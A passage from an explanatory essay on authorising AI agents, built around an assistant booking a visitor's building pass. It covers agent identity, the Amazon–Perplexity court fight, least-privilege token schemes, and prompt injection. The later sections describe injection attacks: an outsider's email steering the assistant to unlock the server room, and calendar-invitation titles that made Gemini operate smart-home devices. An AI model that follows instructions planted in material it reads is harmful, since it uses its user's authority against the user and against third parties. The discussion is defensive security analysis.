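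Many of the paper's questions to the public remain hard to answer. One is whether an agent's identifying information should be permanent or last only for a task. If Maya's assistant keeps one identity for years, an administrator can give it a stable set of rights but may not be able to tell from the log which run booked a pass. A new identity for each task solves that problem but leaves the administrator with thousands of short-lived identities. Another question is whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. If it is tied to software, someone has to decide whether an assistant with a new model is still the same assistant.

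The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November 10 talk (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still describes the project as planned. The project's proposed scope is limited to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can see and control them. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. That makes sense as a place to start, but it excludes the agents that owners are now fighting over in court.

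### Whose consent counts

In OAuth, the person who clicks "accept" in step 3 is the resource owner, defined as anyone able to grant access. Maya fits that definition, but she doesn't own the doors. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user from the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its policies, and note that a user may ask for something the operator prohibits. Maya's building also has a door-software supplier and perhaps a landlord, so the assistant may need consent from others as well as Maya.

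American courts have faced a version of this question with websites. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social-media accounts in one place. In 2008 it used Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

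In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, compared Power Ventures to a man who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe-deposit box. The friend lends him the key, but he carries a shotgun into the bank, which throws him out and tells him not to return. Having the key doesn't entitle him to go back in, because he needs the bank's permission to enter as well as his friend's permission to open the box.

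The rule doesn't depend on the shotgun, though the shotgun makes it easier to side with the bank. According to Mondaq's summary of the decision, a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials, and a third party that continues after a cease-and-desist letter violates the CFAA. But the court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not, by itself, a violation.

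Amazon tried to apply this to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (October 2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued the following month.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*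 (2026) explains that, in her view, the customers' permission made no difference.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4. It held that Perplexity probably wasn't accessing Amazon's computers, because the customer was. The assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). In the bank comparison, the friend has gone to the vault in person and brought a tool. The court didn't overrule *Power Ventures* or decide that a customer's consent outweighs Amazon's refusal.

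The court's reasoning depended heavily on where the agent runs. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, and the court accepted that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's, a point made in a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and four other organisations. The judges did not decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the assistant in a way that let the company itself gain entry. That question applies much more directly to an assistant that runs in its maker's cloud, as Muse does. It would also apply more directly to Maya's assistant if its maker's servers sent the unlock commands.

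The case is still going. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear it, and Search Engine Journal reports that no judge asked for a vote. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a November hearing, the trial judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

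*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by December 1 the judge had trimmed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove them. If the iPhone version does more of its work on Perplexity's servers than the desktop version, the claims could lead the court back to the question the Ninth Circuit left open.

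#### The account holder's right to a helper

The case for the account holder is that customers may already do everything they ask the assistant to do, such as browse and buy on Amazon, so Amazon should not choose the software they use. EFF welcomed the August ruling, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. McCarthy notes that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

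Owners may also refuse agents for reasons other than security. Amazon, which has its own shopping agent, made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to a figure cited by Search Engine Journal. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertisements. If owners had the right to refuse any helper for any reason, they could shut out competitors in the name of access control.

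#### The owner's right to refuse one

Amazon says a business can decide whom it deals with. Constantin reports that Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision not to take part. An owner who can't tell an agent from a customer also can't give the agent tighter limits or shut off one that malfunctions. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, grants that owners need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they should.

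Owners can still rely on contracts. The Ninth Circuit said its ruling didn't stop Amazon from regulating customers through its terms of service. In September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached those terms. This puts the burden on the customer, who accepted the terms, rather than on Meta, which didn't.

Agents need a reason to identify themselves, even if asking them to seems like a fair compromise. When Search Engine Journal checked Amazon's robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may fetch from a website, it disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site. Muse had no agent name that Amazon could add to the file. If a site owner refuses every agent that identifies itself and can't reliably detect the others, agents have an incentive to hide.

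#### The same question at a door

None of these rulings concerned a building, and they interpret US law. The risks of building access also fall on different people. When a shopping agent makes a mistake, the customer who chose it usually bears at least part of the loss. If Maya's assistant gives a stranger a third-floor pass, the risk falls on the people who work there, who never agreed to the assistant. The building's owner therefore has a strong claim to refuse an agent on an administrator account, whatever the owner's other motives. A tenant who finds a phone app hard to use, and wants an assistant to open the door of their own flat, has a much stronger claim to choose their own helper than an administrator does.

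The owner of Maya's building could reasonably forbid assistants from using people's logins and still allow an assistant with its own name and a short list of rights. An administrator has to turn on Genea's connector, so using it already requires the organisation's consent. If Maya gives the assistant her password instead, only she has to agree.

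## Narrowing a grant to one door, one visitor and two hours

Checking a request against Maya's clearance, the assistant's clearance and the current grant leaves out the organisation that runs the building, which may forbid things that Maya and her assistant could otherwise both do. Write *R* for everything the organisation's rules allow. The assistant's effective authority, meaning what it can actually do on this errand, is then

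*C*(*u*) ∩ *C*(*a*) ∩ *R* ∩ *G*.

An operation has to appear in all four sets: the account's rights, the agent's own ceiling, the organisation's rules and the task's grant.

### What each set keeps shut

This example is limited to doors. Maya's administrator account covers all four doors. The assistant's ceiling, which stays the same whoever is asking, covers the lobby, loading dock and third floor. The organisation's rules keep assistants out of the server room, so *R* contains the other three doors. Maya's grant names the third floor and, in case nobody is at reception when Jonas arrives, the lobby. Only those two doors are in every set.

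The table shows what opens if one set goes missing. The last column shows what opens if the receptionist, whose account covers only the lobby, reuses Maya's grant.

| Set removed | Doors open when Maya asks | Doors open when the receptionist asks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lobby, third floor | Lobby |
| Account's rights | Lobby, third floor | Lobby, third floor |
| Agent's ceiling | Lobby, third floor | Lobby |
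| Organisation's rules | Lobby, third floor | Lobby |
| Task's grant | Lobby, loading dock, third floor | Lobby |

When Maya's grant is correct, it is narrower than the other sets, so removing any one of them would not let the assistant open another door, but removing the grant would. The other sets matter when the grant is wrong. Suppose Maya is in a hurry and adds the server room to the grant because Jonas's email asked for it. Her account allows it, but the ceiling and the rules both exclude it, so both would have to fail before the assistant could open that door. Without the grant, ceiling and rules, the assistant could open the same four doors as someone with a borrowed administrator login.

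Cloud services already combine permissions in this way. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a guide to Amazon's cloud platform, explains that a user's own policy, a "permissions boundary" that caps it and an organisation-wide policy must all allow an action. A program that opens a temporary session can also pass in a session policy, which narrows the rights further, much as Maya's grant does. The match isn't perfect, because a policy attached to the resource itself can change how the session policy applies.

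Some suppliers also limit which permissions an agent can have. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, even an administrator can't grant an agent certain permissions, such as full control of all user accounts. A door-software company could likewise withhold permission to edit access rules from every agent, so that an assistant can't rewrite its own limits.

So the sets must include operations and their details as well as doors. Surapani and colleagues list several places to apply least privilege to an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the details of each call, the data that comes back, and what it passes to a helper. For Jonas's visit, the assistant might see the tool for creating passes but not the rule editor. The grant would fix the visitor, door and hours, and the door software's reply would leave out everyone else's badge details.

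### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

If Maya's assistant hands part of the job to a helper, the helper should get less authority than the assistant has. Security engineers call this attenuation. The assistant could ask the login service for a narrower token each time, but *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

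A macaroon is a list of conditions with one signature at the end. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The door software makes the first signature from a secret key *K*, which it keeps to itself, and an identifier for the macaroon. Each added condition *c* then goes through the function with the previous signature as its key:

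*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

Suppose the starting macaroon lets its holder create visitor passes. The receptionist turns out to be working on Thursday, so the grant can drop the lobby, and three conditions describe what is left:

- *c*₁: the door is the third floor.
- *c*₂: the visitor is Jonas.
- *c*₃: the pass works only between 10:00 and 12:00 on Thursday.

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the three conditions and the last signature, *s*₃, but not *s*₀, *s*₁ or *s*₂. When a request arrives, the door software starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₃. If they match, it checks that the request meets every condition.

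A helper that receives this macaroon can add a fourth condition by using the signature *s*₃ as the next key. It might add an expiry time for the macaroon itself, since *c*₃ limits only the hours on the pass. But the helper can't drop *c*₃, because a macaroon with only the first two conditions would need the signature *s*₂, which the helper never received and can't work out from *s*₃. Adding "the door is the server room" wouldn't help either, because the software checks every condition and would then require the door to be both the third floor and the server room.

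To limit both the assistant and the helper, the door software has to add the three conditions before it gives the assistant the macaroon. If the assistant receives an unrestricted macaroon and adds the conditions only to the copy it passes on, the helper can book only Jonas's visit, but the assistant can still book anyone's.

A condition can also require proof from another service. For example, the macaroon could require a recent statement from the visitor calendar that Jonas's appointment is still on. The calendar would issue that statement as a separate, short-lived macaroon, which the door software could verify without connecting directly to the calendar.

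*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines what it means for a macaroon scheme to be secure and analyses several versions. The main drawbacks of macaroons are practical. A macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief can use it for anything its conditions allow. In the HMAC version, only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires *K* and anyone with *K* could forge one. Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, although his slides also show their conditions attached to ordinary OAuth tokens, where the earliest expiry time applies.

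*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes giving AI agents tokens based on macaroons or on Biscuits, a similar kind of token. In its example, an agent can use a Google Drive connector only to read one project folder. The idea would suit a door connector well, but it is still a proposal.

### How a correct grant becomes a broad token

Maya's grant can state the right limits, but the credential presented to the lock may omit them. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an assistant send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both limits, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service receives only the credential, so it will accept any message to anyone.

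The same thing happens in Maya's building if the closest permission the login service offers is "unlock doors". The approved policy specifies the third floor, Jonas and Thursday, but the token cannot record these limits. With every component working as designed, the door server checks that the token is genuine and in date, then unlocks whichever door the assistant names. Even the narrower token described earlier, with the scope "visitor-pass:create", would let the assistant create a pass for any visitor and any door unless another check stopped it.

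Zhou and Zhang give a condition for avoiding this. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M*(*P*) the credentials and checks that put it into practice. Write ℰ(*M*(*P*)) for every effect those controls permit, and ⟦*P*⟧ for everything the policy allows. Since door software and policies describe things differently, α translates the effects into the policy's terms. Then

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

The controls must permit only what the approved policy allows. The "unlock doors" token fails this condition because it permits opening the server room at three on Sunday morning, even if the assistant never tries to. Controls that wrongly refused Jonas a pass would be a nuisance, but they would still meet the condition because they wouldn't let in anyone the policy excludes.

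The translation α can go wrong in ordinary ways. The door software might list the third floor as door 17. If an electrician swaps two controllers during a renovation and nobody updates the records, a check that correctly allows door 17 could open the server room. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that describes what it can read, send and change, but someone has to keep the contract up to date. If a software update makes every third-floor pass open the loading dock too, Maya's grant may no longer cover the tool, even though its name and settings look the same.

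The software that connects models to tools can also drop the limits on a grant. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools a model can use but don't authorise each call by default. Such a framework could hide the rule editor from Maya's assistant but still let it create a pass for any door. Tomašev and colleagues similarly say that MCP gives a caller full use of a tool, with no built-in way to narrow that access.

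Either the token has to carry the missing limits, as a macaroon does, or a check in front of the door software has to apply them. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, can grant a user a tool for a limited time and keep separate permissions for the things the tool reaches. If no developer writes those separate permissions, a two-hour grant of the unlock tool covers every door.

### Choosing a plan that needs less

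The assistant can often do the same job with less authority by using a different method. It needs permission for only one operation to create a timed visitor pass through a connector, but it needs Maya's whole administrator session to fill in the form on the administration page in her browser. Jonas gets an identical pass either way. In the notation used earlier, *A*(pass) lies within *G* but *A*(session) doesn't, so the assistant should create the pass through the connector.

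Two plans are sometimes harder to rank because neither permission includes the other. A pass works for longer than a single remote unlock, but only for Jonas, so someone has to decide which risk matters more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in software tools, where the smallest sufficient set of permissions may not be unique. It discusses ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose low-privilege tools. The benchmark leaves out cases where human reviewers find the difference in privilege ambiguous, so an administrator can learn little about close calls from a good score.

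Zhou and Zhang propose showing the user the plans that would work and what each one exposes. They also suggest authorising limited exploration first, since an agent may not know its options. Maya's assistant could read the list of doors and pass types, pick a plan, and then ask for permission to carry it out.

### Who writes the limits

An administrator can write the limits by hand. Maya's building has four doors and a few operations, so a rule such as "an assistant may create a pass for one named visitor, at any one door except the server room, for up to four hours" would take a few minutes to write. A colleague could check it before anyone relied on it.

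Writing rules by hand gets harder as an agent connects to more services. Microsoft (2026) warns that access to email, files and other systems can look low-risk when each is considered separately, while the combination lets an agent do things that nobody approved as a whole. For example, an assistant that can read everyone's calendar and create passes could work out when the third floor will be empty and let someone in then. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes restricting an agent by forbidden combinations as well as by its role and current task, though someone still has to identify those combinations.

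#### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver, which is ordinary optimisation software, to choose an agent's permissions. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes would allow each call in it. The solver picks the least permissive set of scopes that covers the plan, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve any new ones. It then checks each call and attaches the user's credentials only to calls the scopes allow, so the agent never holds the credentials.

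Write *x*ₛ = 1 if the solver chooses scope *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

while making sure that at least one chosen scope allows each call. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it allows.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the narrowest grant overall. Suppose the plan has two calls, "list doors" and "create pass". One scope allows "list doors" and one other call, and another allows "create pass" and two others. A third scope allows both of the calls in the plan and two others. The first two scopes allow five calls in total and the third allows four, so the solver chooses the third. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 calls can be authorised through more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

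Counting calls is a crude way to measure danger, especially at a door, because editing the rules and reading the door's status each count as one call. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, and a door system should use one that gives rule editing a very high weight.

In a test using made-up requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, each language model received the plan and the list of scopes and had to choose the least privilege that would work. The proprietary models matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. When the proprietary models were wrong, they usually chose too much privilege. On tasks that spanned several services, GPT 5's choices allowed on average 12% more calls than the solver's, and Qwen 3's allowed more than twice as many.

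Those models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the solver's answer is predictable, and MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. Asking GPT 5 to choose cost about six cents per request on the tasks that spanned several services. The comparison can't reveal the solver's mistakes, because Zhu and colleagues treated its answers as correct.

They also used the solver to check real connectors and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only but requested permissions that also let it change and delete email.

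MiniScope would produce a much broader grant than Maya's. It accepts the agent's plan without looking for one that needs less access. It also doesn't restrict the details of a call, so for Jonas's visit it could choose the "create visitor passes" permission but wouldn't limit the passes to Jonas or the third floor. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out finer limits because they worried that people would face too many questions and approve everything without reading.

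#### Conseca

Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), does restrict the details of each call. A language model writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it. The policy states which calls the agent may make, what each call may contain, and why. For Jonas's visit, it could allow a pass only for the right visitor, door and hours.

The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and any information the developer has chosen to trust, such as a list of email addresses. It doesn't receive the contents of emails, so a hostile email can't alter the policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar precaution for coding agents. Before any text from the code repository is available, software takes a prediction of the authority a task will need and makes it the upper limit.

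Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype built on Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20 file and email tasks. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a fixed rule that blocked all changes, because every task required changing something.

They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to another employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had asked only for help sorting email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what the urgent emails requested. Conseca completed about as many tasks as the permissive fixed rule, which didn't stop inappropriate forwarding.

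That is encouraging, but 20 invented tasks and one planted email can't show how often a model will write a bad policy. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for replies to any urgent work email, but the policy requires the word "urgent" in the reply's subject line. It might therefore block a reply to an urgent email titled "Server down". Surapani and colleagues raise the opposite worry about PAuth, another system that derives limits from a user's words. They warn that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended.

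It makes sense for a building administrator to write the outer limits by hand and let a model fill in the visitor, door and hours. A mistake by the model could then let Jonas in at the wrong hour, but it couldn't give him access to the server room. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to add expert-written rules, user confirmation or both in high-risk cases, and they give "unlocking a door" as an example.

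### When a narrow grant gets in the way

Suppose Jonas's train is late and his work runs past noon. At 12:05 he comes back from the car park with a spare part, and the third-floor door won't open. Maya is in a meeting. The easiest way to prevent a repeat is to give every contractor an all-day pass for the whole building. Microsoft describes teams doing much the same with agents, granting broader access than they intended and rarely revisiting it.

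Some evidence supports the objection that narrow grants stop useful work. Conseca's agent completed two fewer tasks than the unrestricted one, partly because its policy blocked harmless steps such as creating an empty file for a summary. A more capable agent might have finished them another way. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least privilege should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

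Allowing a grant to be expanded later answers part of the objection. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MCP recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. Parkinson and colleagues propose making the more consequential changes harder to obtain.

Each request for more authority may interrupt someone, though. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. Choosing "always allow" soon ends the interruptions but leaves the assistant with a broad, permanent grant.

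Maya can avoid some of these interruptions by letting the assistant extend Jonas's pass until 13:00, for the same door on the same day. If the grant is a macaroon, it has to include the extra hour from the start, because nobody can loosen a condition later. If Jonas runs late, the assistant can then extend the pass without calling Maya out of her meeting. Sending him to another floor would still need her approval, and letting him into the server room would require the organisation to change its rules.

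## When text from an outsider directs the agent

Jonas can't edit the building's rules or Maya's grant, but he can email her, and her assistant reads her email. If he writes that he also needs access to the server room and the assistant lets him in, he has used Maya's authority without her knowledge. Programmers ran into the same weakness in the 1970s with a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

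### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and save them in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

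The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Better authentication wouldn't have helped, because the operating system had correctly identified the compiler. In a version from University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler itself updates the billing file to record processor time. The access check tests whether the compiler may write to that file, so it correctly allows the write.

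The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it. Its programmers wanted it to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one applied when it requested access to a file.

Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to send debugging output to SYSX, but some people might be entitled to put a file there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then it would have to be changed whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Requiring both the compiler and the customer to have permission for every write would have protected BILL, but it would also have blocked the statistics, since customers had no right to write to STAT. Tymshare eventually let programs choose which of their two authorities to use for a request. That worked for the compiler, but other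 programs needed more than two.

Hardy concluded that the system needed capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier. The compiler would hold a ticket for STAT, and the customer would give it a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A ticket both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A customer with no right to change BILL would have no ticket for that file, so the compiler wouldn't have to check names. Hardy's employer sold a capability-based operating system, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is still sound.

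### An email to Maya

Maya's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, with her administrator account corresponding to the licence and the server room to the billing file. If the model treats the request in Jonas's email as part of the job, it sends the door software a command to add the server room to his pass. The door software checks whether Maya's account has permission to do that, and the check passes because it does.

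Jonas may believe he needs the room, or someone else may have written the email in his name. Both cases are prompt injection, because the model follows the email's instructions as if Maya had written them.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which an outsider's text gets the assistant to use the user's authority. They suggest tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of information came from. Both matter for Maya's inbox, since she has authorised the assistant to read it and strangers can write to it. Before adding a door to the pass, a system should check that the assistant has the authority to add it and that the person who asked for the door was entitled to ask. Door software that sees only Maya's account can't make the second check.

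An outsider can influence an AI assistant in more ways than the customer could influence the compiler in the 1988 example. Tymshare's compiler received the customer's file name in an input meant for file names, so the customer could change where the output went but couldn't give the compiler a new job. A language model reads Maya's request and Jonas's email in one stream of text, so an outsider can influence which operation the assistant chooses as well as which door it applies to. Some defences use software outside the model to separate instructions from data again.

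The compiler was also predictable. It would have overwritten BILL every time, so the staff could reproduce the fault and test a repair. A model's decisions are probabilistic. It may ignore a sentence in an email nineteen times and act on it the twentieth, or ignore one wording and follow another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

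1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare, where the compiler's programmers could have fixed in code which ticket went with which output. An assistant makes that choice as it works. If it holds only a ticket for Jonas's pass to the third floor, it can't open the server room, even if an email asks it to. But if it holds tickets for all four doors, it chooses among them after reading the email, so the email can influence the choice.

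### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that an outsider could use text to operate equipment in a real home. They attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, in its phone app and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send an email or a calendar invitation, but has no special equipment or expertise in attacking AI models.

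For the smart-home attacks, the researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent fetched the titles and passed them to the central planning model. Google's design allowed only this planner to start other agents, and agents did not share their working context. But the planner still had to read the calendar agent's output, which included the planted text. After another ordinary message from the user, the planner called the agent that controls the home.

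In separate demonstrations, the assistant opened the windows, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights. None unlocked a door, although the same agent can control smart locks. Other attacks in the study deleted calendar events, leaked the subject lines of emails and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

Stricter calendar settings may block a stranger's invitation. But Nassi and colleagues point out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a coworker or a former friend. A contractor who has exchanged emails with Maya would also get past a filter for unknown senders.

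The risk ratings use a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. It scores likelihood by averaging six factors, each marked from 0 to 3, with higher marks for easier attacks. The home attacks scored 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, the knowledge needed and what the user had to do. Their average, 2.5, counts as "very likely". The impact score is the worst score among four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy.

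| Device | Worst harm considered | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Someone photographs the resident at home | Critical |
| Boiler | A minor physical effect in the home | High |
| Lights | A minor physical effect in the home | High |

Nassi and colleagues classed a possible break-in through the window as "severe", one step below the privacy harm. On that basis alone, the window threat would have rated "very high". They report that 73% of all their threats rated high or worse, but the ratings they list come to 10 of 14, or 71%. The likelihood scores reflect how easily someone could attempt an attack, so they aren't success rates.

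The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of them working. Google said it had added classifiers that look for injected instructions, stricter handling of links, and more user confirmations for sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they recommended would reduce the window's rating to medium and the other two to low. They based these estimates on scores for how much harder an attack would become, and did not repeat the attacks.

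### How often injection succeeds in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed figures. The table shows results for Claude Fable 5.1 from the system card (a report on a model's testing) that Anthropic released in September 2026. The safeguards in the last column are separate programs that scan incoming material for injected instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions.

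| Test | What the percentage measures | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, using a fixed set of attacks | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Share of attempts that succeed, with 200 per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding with a stronger attacker | The same | 56.87% | 12.80% |
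| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | The same | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Share of attempts that succeed, with 10 per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |

The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that people had submitted in public competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on a single attempt. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

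In the two coding tests, the attacker is a program that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. Real attackers seldom get that much practice on their target, so Anthropic regards these tests as deliberately harsh. The stronger version found at least one successful attack in 38 of the 40 scenarios without safeguards, and in 36 with them.

Fable 5.1 didn't answer every request, however. When a classifier blocks a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but a system that uses both models is still exposed to attacks that work on the older one.

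An attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker. In the coding scenarios, the rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.68% for the first attacker and 90.93% for the stronger one. The model's rate on the fixed benchmark also changed, from 2.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's July 2026 card to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added to the benchmark.

The number of attempts can affect the success rate just as much. In the July results, one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Attacks apparently fail many times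 in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an average can hide a weak spot that attackers can exploit reliably.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol covered direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in emails, web pages or other material that the agent handles. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded in August, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Jonas's email is an indirect attack.

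Companies' figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors and scored resistance, so higher is better. The harms in the Gray Swan benchmark include leaking data, destroying data and moving money. A building administrator can't use any of these percentages to estimate the chance that an email will get an agent to open a door.

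### Better models or less authority

The main argument for relying on better-trained models is how fast they have improved. In the same 129 browser scenarios, without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in May to 3.70% for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A good model can also catch attacks that a limit on its authority would allow. Suppose Maya's grant lets the assistant create Jonas's pass and email him the entry code. An outsider then writes in Jonas's name, asking for the code to be sent to a new address. The door, the visitor and the hours all match the grant, but whoever receives the code can walk in as Jonas. A careful model might notice the new address and ask Maya about it. She could write Jonas's address into the grant beforehand, but she is unlikely to think of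 every detail that an outsider might try to change.

However, nobody has shown a model that resists every attack, and a perfect score on a set of tests doesn't rule out new attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on an attack success rate of 0% in those 129 scenarios, which Opus 5 achieved only with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Willison also reports that in a few runs, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful program.

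OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In March 2026 it advised designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. OpenAI said in the same guidance that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. Training may make such tricks work less often, but plenty of intelligent people still fall for them.

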